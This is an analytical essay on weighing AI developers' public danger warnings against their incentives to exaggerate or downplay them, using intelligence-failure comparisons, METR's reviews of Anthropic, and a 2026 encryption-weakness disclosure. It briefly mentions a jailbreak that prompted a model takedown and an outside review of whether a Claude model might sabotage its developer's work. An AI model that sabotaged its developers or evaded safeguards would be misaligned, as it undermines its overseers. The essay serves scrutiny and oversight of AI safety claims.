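AI developers that warn about their models also sell them. The CIA made no money when people believed Iraq had mobile biological weapons labs, but an AI developer may win customers if people believe its model matches a virologist's expertise. The same belief may also lead it to lose customers, or even the right to sell the model. A developer has reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down, and outsiders have to judge which are stronger for a particular claim.

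### Reasons to exaggerate

The oldest accusation against AI developers is that they call their products dangerous to advertise them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator, GPT-2, but held back the full version because it said people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and hype and of preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. OpenAI, which called the delay an experiment in responsible disclosure, published the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't prove OpenAI had exaggerated, since it had claimed only that misuse was possible, but the delay did bring it a great deal of publicity.

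Critics also accuse developers of using fear to obtain rules that hurt their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulation would wipe out open-source models, which anyone can download. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied to Sacks that the company sold to tens of thousands of start-ups and had no reason to harm them. He added that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue under $500 million.

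The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but it doesn't answer LeCun, because a large company's open models could still fall under such a law. The accusers also had interests of their own, since Sacks wanted fewer rules and LeCun's employer published open models. Amodei has since asked for more regulation, including a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, according to White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business, in a letter to a British parliamentary committee. Such a limit would bind the fastest developers first, including Anthropic, but it could still suit a leading company if it stopped others from overtaking.

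A warning can also justify restricting access to a model. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts that Anthropic judged the hacking abilities of its Mythos 5 model too dangerous for a normal release and gave controlled access to people who defend computer networks. That may have been sensible, but it let the company choose its customers and keep its best model away from rivals who might learn from it. No public document shows that commercial motives drove the decision.

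### Reasons to play the danger down

Mythos also shows that a dangerous reputation can hurt a developer. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take down both Mythos and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards). It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, describes the government's conduct as seemingly punitive and arbitrary. Losing its best products for 18 days gives a developer a reason to word its next warning more mildly.

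In at least one case, Anthropic was calmer in public than in private. In August 2026 it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which the evaluator METR had read. The private report's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it left out the most important uncertainty, which was whether the factor had already passed two.

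METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that the review had some influence, though Anthropic may already have been planning the change. Investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, which encourages caution. But rapid progress may frighten some investors and attract others, so the filing does not show whether the company was inclined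 to overstate or understate it.

Anthropic has also published information it had strong reasons to hide. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap the company disclosed in its own report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block dangerous biology did not run on the platforms where contractors held conversations used for human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there. The same setting turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find suspicious requests later without searching the raw transcripts.

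This disclosure is easier to believe than a warning that makes the product look good, because it embarrassed the company. It also shows that Anthropic failed to act fully on its own warning, though this was more likely an oversight than a sign that the company secretly doubted the danger. For almost a year, outsiders who trusted the company's account of its safeguards had no way to discover the gap.

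An AI developer can benefit both from alarm about AI in general and from reassurance about its own products. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new ones as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". These ratings take the company's safeguards into account, so they don't contradict its warnings about what a model could do without them. But a company's admission that a product already on sale is dangerous deserves more weight than its forecast about the whole industry, because the admission could hurt the company far more.

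### An agency's incentives

Agencies have similar incentives. A large threat helps protect a budget, as the Air Force knew during the missile gap. An agency that misses an attack can expect an inquiry, and its analysts may overcorrect, as they did over Iraq. A developer may also fear blame, because if someone used its model in an attack, lawyers would search its files for signs that it had known of the danger. A company that has said it "cannot rule out" the danger has some protection against the charge of hiding it, which is a reason to discount that phrase.

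An intelligence agency serves one government, and its leaders usually know what that government hopes to hear. An AI developer also has reasons to please governments, which regulate it and buy from it. Anthropic, for example, makes a version of Claude for government use. But officials who want American companies to lead may prefer reassurance, while officials who want new powers may prefer alarm. Knowing that a developer wants to please Washington is therefore not enough to predict whether it will overstate or understate a threat.

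Intelligence agencies also have some practices that AI developers lack, such as publishing dissents within their assessments. Even the October 2002 estimate on Iraq included dissents. A developer is free to publish a single company view, even if its own biologists disagreed about the tests.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Intelligence agencies usually have to find out what another country is hiding, but an AI developer owns the model it is describing. It doesn't need a defector to tell it what the model can do, so most of the problems with Curveball cannot arise. But when Anthropic tries to work out who is using Claude and why, it faces false accounts and disguised locations, which puts it in a position much more like an agency's. An outsider might reasonably trust the company on whether its model answered a question and still doubt its judgment of the person who asked.

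The developer can also repeat its tests. The CIA apparently had one soil sample from Khartoum, and the yellow rain samples no longer exist, but a company can give the same model to another hundred beginners next month. Trials with people are slow and expensive, but the company still has much less excuse for a result based on little data. It should also keep the tested version available, because an outside team can't repeat the same experiment with a newer model.

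But the company decides who may run those tests. At Sverdlovsk, the accused government kept investigators out. A developer both makes the claim and controls access to the model, so if it refuses access, it can't blame a hostile foreign government. Its refusal is therefore somewhat better evidence of a weak case than American silence about a spy would be. It is still not strong evidence, since the developer could also refuse because an unfiltered model in careless hands would be the danger it describes.

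Rival developers provide a check that agencies seldom have. No American agency could have built a copy of the Soviet germ programme to see whether Pasechnik was right, but OpenAI can test whether a model about as capable as Anthropic's gives beginners similar help. Agreement between the two would be weaker evidence if they hired the same outside testers or used the same questions, and both might benefit from raising the same alarm. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better check because outsiders need no permission to test them. They usually trail the best private models, so they are more useful for checking older warnings than recent ones.

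The claim also changes with every model release. Inspectors could in principle count Iraq's anthrax stocks, and any destruction of those stocks was permanent. But finding one model harmless gives little evidence about its successor. Frequent releases could still help outsiders, because a company that issues several warnings a year could soon build up a record for someone to score, as Mandel and Barnes did for the Canadian analysts. The company would have to state its expectations as probabilities and specify what test would settle them.

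Finally, a real capability may never lead to an attack. The warnings about Ukraine concerned whether Moscow would invade by a certain season, so events could confirm or refute them. A model might be able to guide a beginner through every step of making a weapon even if no beginner who wanted one ever used it. Researchers can measure that capability without waiting for harm. If they don't, some people will take years without an attack as proof that the warnings were exaggerated, and others will take them as proof that the safeguards worked.

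### Reading the redacted pages

One remedy is to let an outsider read what the public cannot. In 2026 METR did this several times at Anthropic. For a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and assessed the redactions, including their scope and the company's reasons for them. In May METR (2026) published a more critical review of the February risk report, finding that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the section. A reviewer who sometimes disagrees is much more useful to outsiders than one who always approves, whose approval would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and so would not be evidence.

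For that review, METR saw five redacted passages and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. But the section relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had left out altogether, and METR did not examine whether leaving it out was appropriate. The number of redactions in a document can therefore understate how much evidence was withheld, because evidence that is never mentioned doesn't need to be redacted.

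The most ambitious review came in the autumn, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

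METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so reading it would not have settled the question for everyone.

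Anthropic made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers go faster. When Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked about this in November, White replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Legislators have sometimes gained more access to intelligence agencies' secrets. The US Senate's committees read the classified files on Team B and on Curveball, though only after the damage was done. A spy who is named may be in danger for life, but Anthropic has little reason to keep hiding a discovery once competitors have made it too, so it could promise to publish after a fixed period.

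METR's independence has limits too. It took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn review but used free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for a model's work. METR also depends on several large developers for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, METR tried not to invite striking comparisons between them. A reader's comment on the report pointed to a footnote in which METR acknowledged that companies could leave the process silently and that it had set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. If companies with bad results can leave unseen, the published reviews will make the industry look safer than it is. METR stood by its findings but called for clearer standards of disclosure.

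These reviews of Anthropic covered sabotage and automated research. A similar review of the biological evidence would need virologists with access to the questions, the answers and the conversations.

### Checks by governments

A government can recruit such people and give them security clearances. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests developers' models. But a tester that relies on voluntary access has to worry about losing it, as METR does. The European Commission is in a stronger position. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since the 2nd of that month, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Biological Weapons Convention has never given anyone comparable powers over a government's laboratories. However, some lawyers argue that the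 Act's research exemption covers companies' internal testing, which is where the first evidence of a new danger will usually appear.

Hersman proposes a permanent centre where American officials and developers would exchange classified information, starting with biological risks. Companies would learn what real attackers are trying to do, which Anthropic has admitted it knows too little about, and officials would learn about suspicious users and dangerous results. Current law discourages such exchanges. Export controls restrict the sharing of weapons-related findings and carry criminal penalties, so a company may be safer saying nothing. Rivals that pool information may also break competition law. Hersman would give companies legal protection and bar officials from using the information companies share to punish them.

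The centre would probably improve the warnings, but it could make them harder for outsiders to judge. Circular reporting could result if a company reported a suspicious laboratory, the government issued an alert based on that report, and the company then cited the alert as confirmation. Officials could reduce the problem by stating in each alert whether they had any evidence that did not come from the company.

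### The encryption warning of December 2026

A recent warning about encryption shows how hard this already is. Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems meant to be too hard to solve. The newer "post-quantum" standards use different problems, chosen to resist future quantum computers.

| Date | Who | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | A theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the newer standards, with the research published |
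| 2 December | US National Security Agency (NSA) | AI companies' discoveries were "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information |
| 2 December | NSA and two other federal bodies | The discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The discovery was new and valid, and concerned algorithms in current use |
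| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models |

Outside cryptographers could read the November research and soon judged that it did not threaten encryption in practice. They could not assess the later findings because Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, in their joint statement, named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The two companies had consulted the US government closely on "what to disclose and when".

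The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two American statements of 2 December. They are compatible if the attack is slow or expensive. A foreign service can record secret messages now and decrypt them years later, so even a slow attack matters a great deal to a spy agency, though hardly at all to someone checking a bank balance. Officials did not explain this, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged that week.

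Britain confirmed the discovery but gave few details. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as saying that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He said that there was no immediate threat and that the discovery was unrelated to Anthropic's November paper, but he would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery, Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA.

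Whitehouse did not say whether British mathematicians had checked the work. If they had, it hardly matters that the Americans supplied it, because a mathematical argument can be tested without trusting whoever wrote it. If, for example, they would approve a correct argument 90% of the time and a wrong one 2% of the time, their confirmation would have a likelihood ratio of 45. If they had received only the NSA's conclusion, they might have repeated it almost as readily if it were wrong, and the ratio would be close to 1. Whitehouse's firm wording suggests that they did check the work, but doesn't prove it. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA, but this isn't independent evidence if the office was relying on the NCSC.

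Discovery by two rivals is better support. The companies wrote that they had "separately found weaknesses", though not that they had found the same ones. They are also moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. That is expensive, and companies seldom do this to support a story they know to be false. The discovery is very probably real, but outsiders can't judge how much it breaks or how soon anyone could use it.

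Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who know are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy, leaving everyone else to work from fragments. One respected cryptographer heard from a source that a widely used method called P-256 was broken. Another inferred that methods of that kind had a weakness, based on which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out. The inference is more useful to outsiders because they can read the guidance and retrace the reasoning, while the rumour may come from the same few people who briefed everyone else. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA, which both breaks and protects codes, already knew about the weaknesses, but there is no public evidence that it did.

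Secrecy is easier to defend for cryptographic warnings than for biological ones because it can end. Once most systems have moved to the newer standards, the companies can publish their methods with little risk. If the attack is practical, they might prove their claim sooner by breaking a new key created by an outsider, without revealing how they did it. Biologists have no equally safe demonstration, and human bodies cannot be replaced the way a vulnerable cryptographic standard can.

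### Earlier fears about terrorists

Sceptics are also doubtful because officials have predicted terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction before. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans that autumn, such fears helped make the case for invading Iraq. The attacks that followed were much cruder than officials had feared. Islamic State ruled millions of people and recruited widely, but its chemical weapons were mostly chlorine bombs and weak mustard gas. Even Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, killed only 13 people when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

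This record should lower anyone's estimate of how likely a catastrophic attack is in a given year. It is weaker evidence about whether today's claimants are reliable, because the politicians who exaggerated in 2002 are not the people testing models in 2026. Industry leaders have their own reasons to exaggerate, so it is a poor argument to say, as some who take the new warnings seriously do, that the warnings are less likely to be hype because they come from industry leaders rather than politicians.

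A better reply is that the technology has changed. Earlier groups failed largely because the work was too hard for them, and AI might make it easier. Aum also tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but it used a strain from an animal vaccine and apparently harmed nobody. It is unclear whether the cult chose that strain by mistake or could get no other. If it was a mistake, good advice might have prevented it, as with the wrong materials that held back many beginners in the Active Site trial.

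Past failures are also less reassuring than they seem, because there have been few serious attempts. Suppose there were 20, each with a 14% chance of killing thousands. There would be about a 5% chance that all 20 failed, so 20 failures aren't enough to confidently rule out a risk that high, even for attempts made without AI.

Most terrorists have not tried to carry out biological attacks. The gunman who attacked a nightclub in Orlando in 2016 killed 49 people, almost ten times as many as the anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to an experienced government anthrax researcher. Guns and vehicles are easier to get and more reliable than germs, and a chatbot that explains virology does not remove that advantage. The history of terrorism is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of frequent biological attacks, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a model can help a beginner in the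 laboratory, which researchers can test directly.
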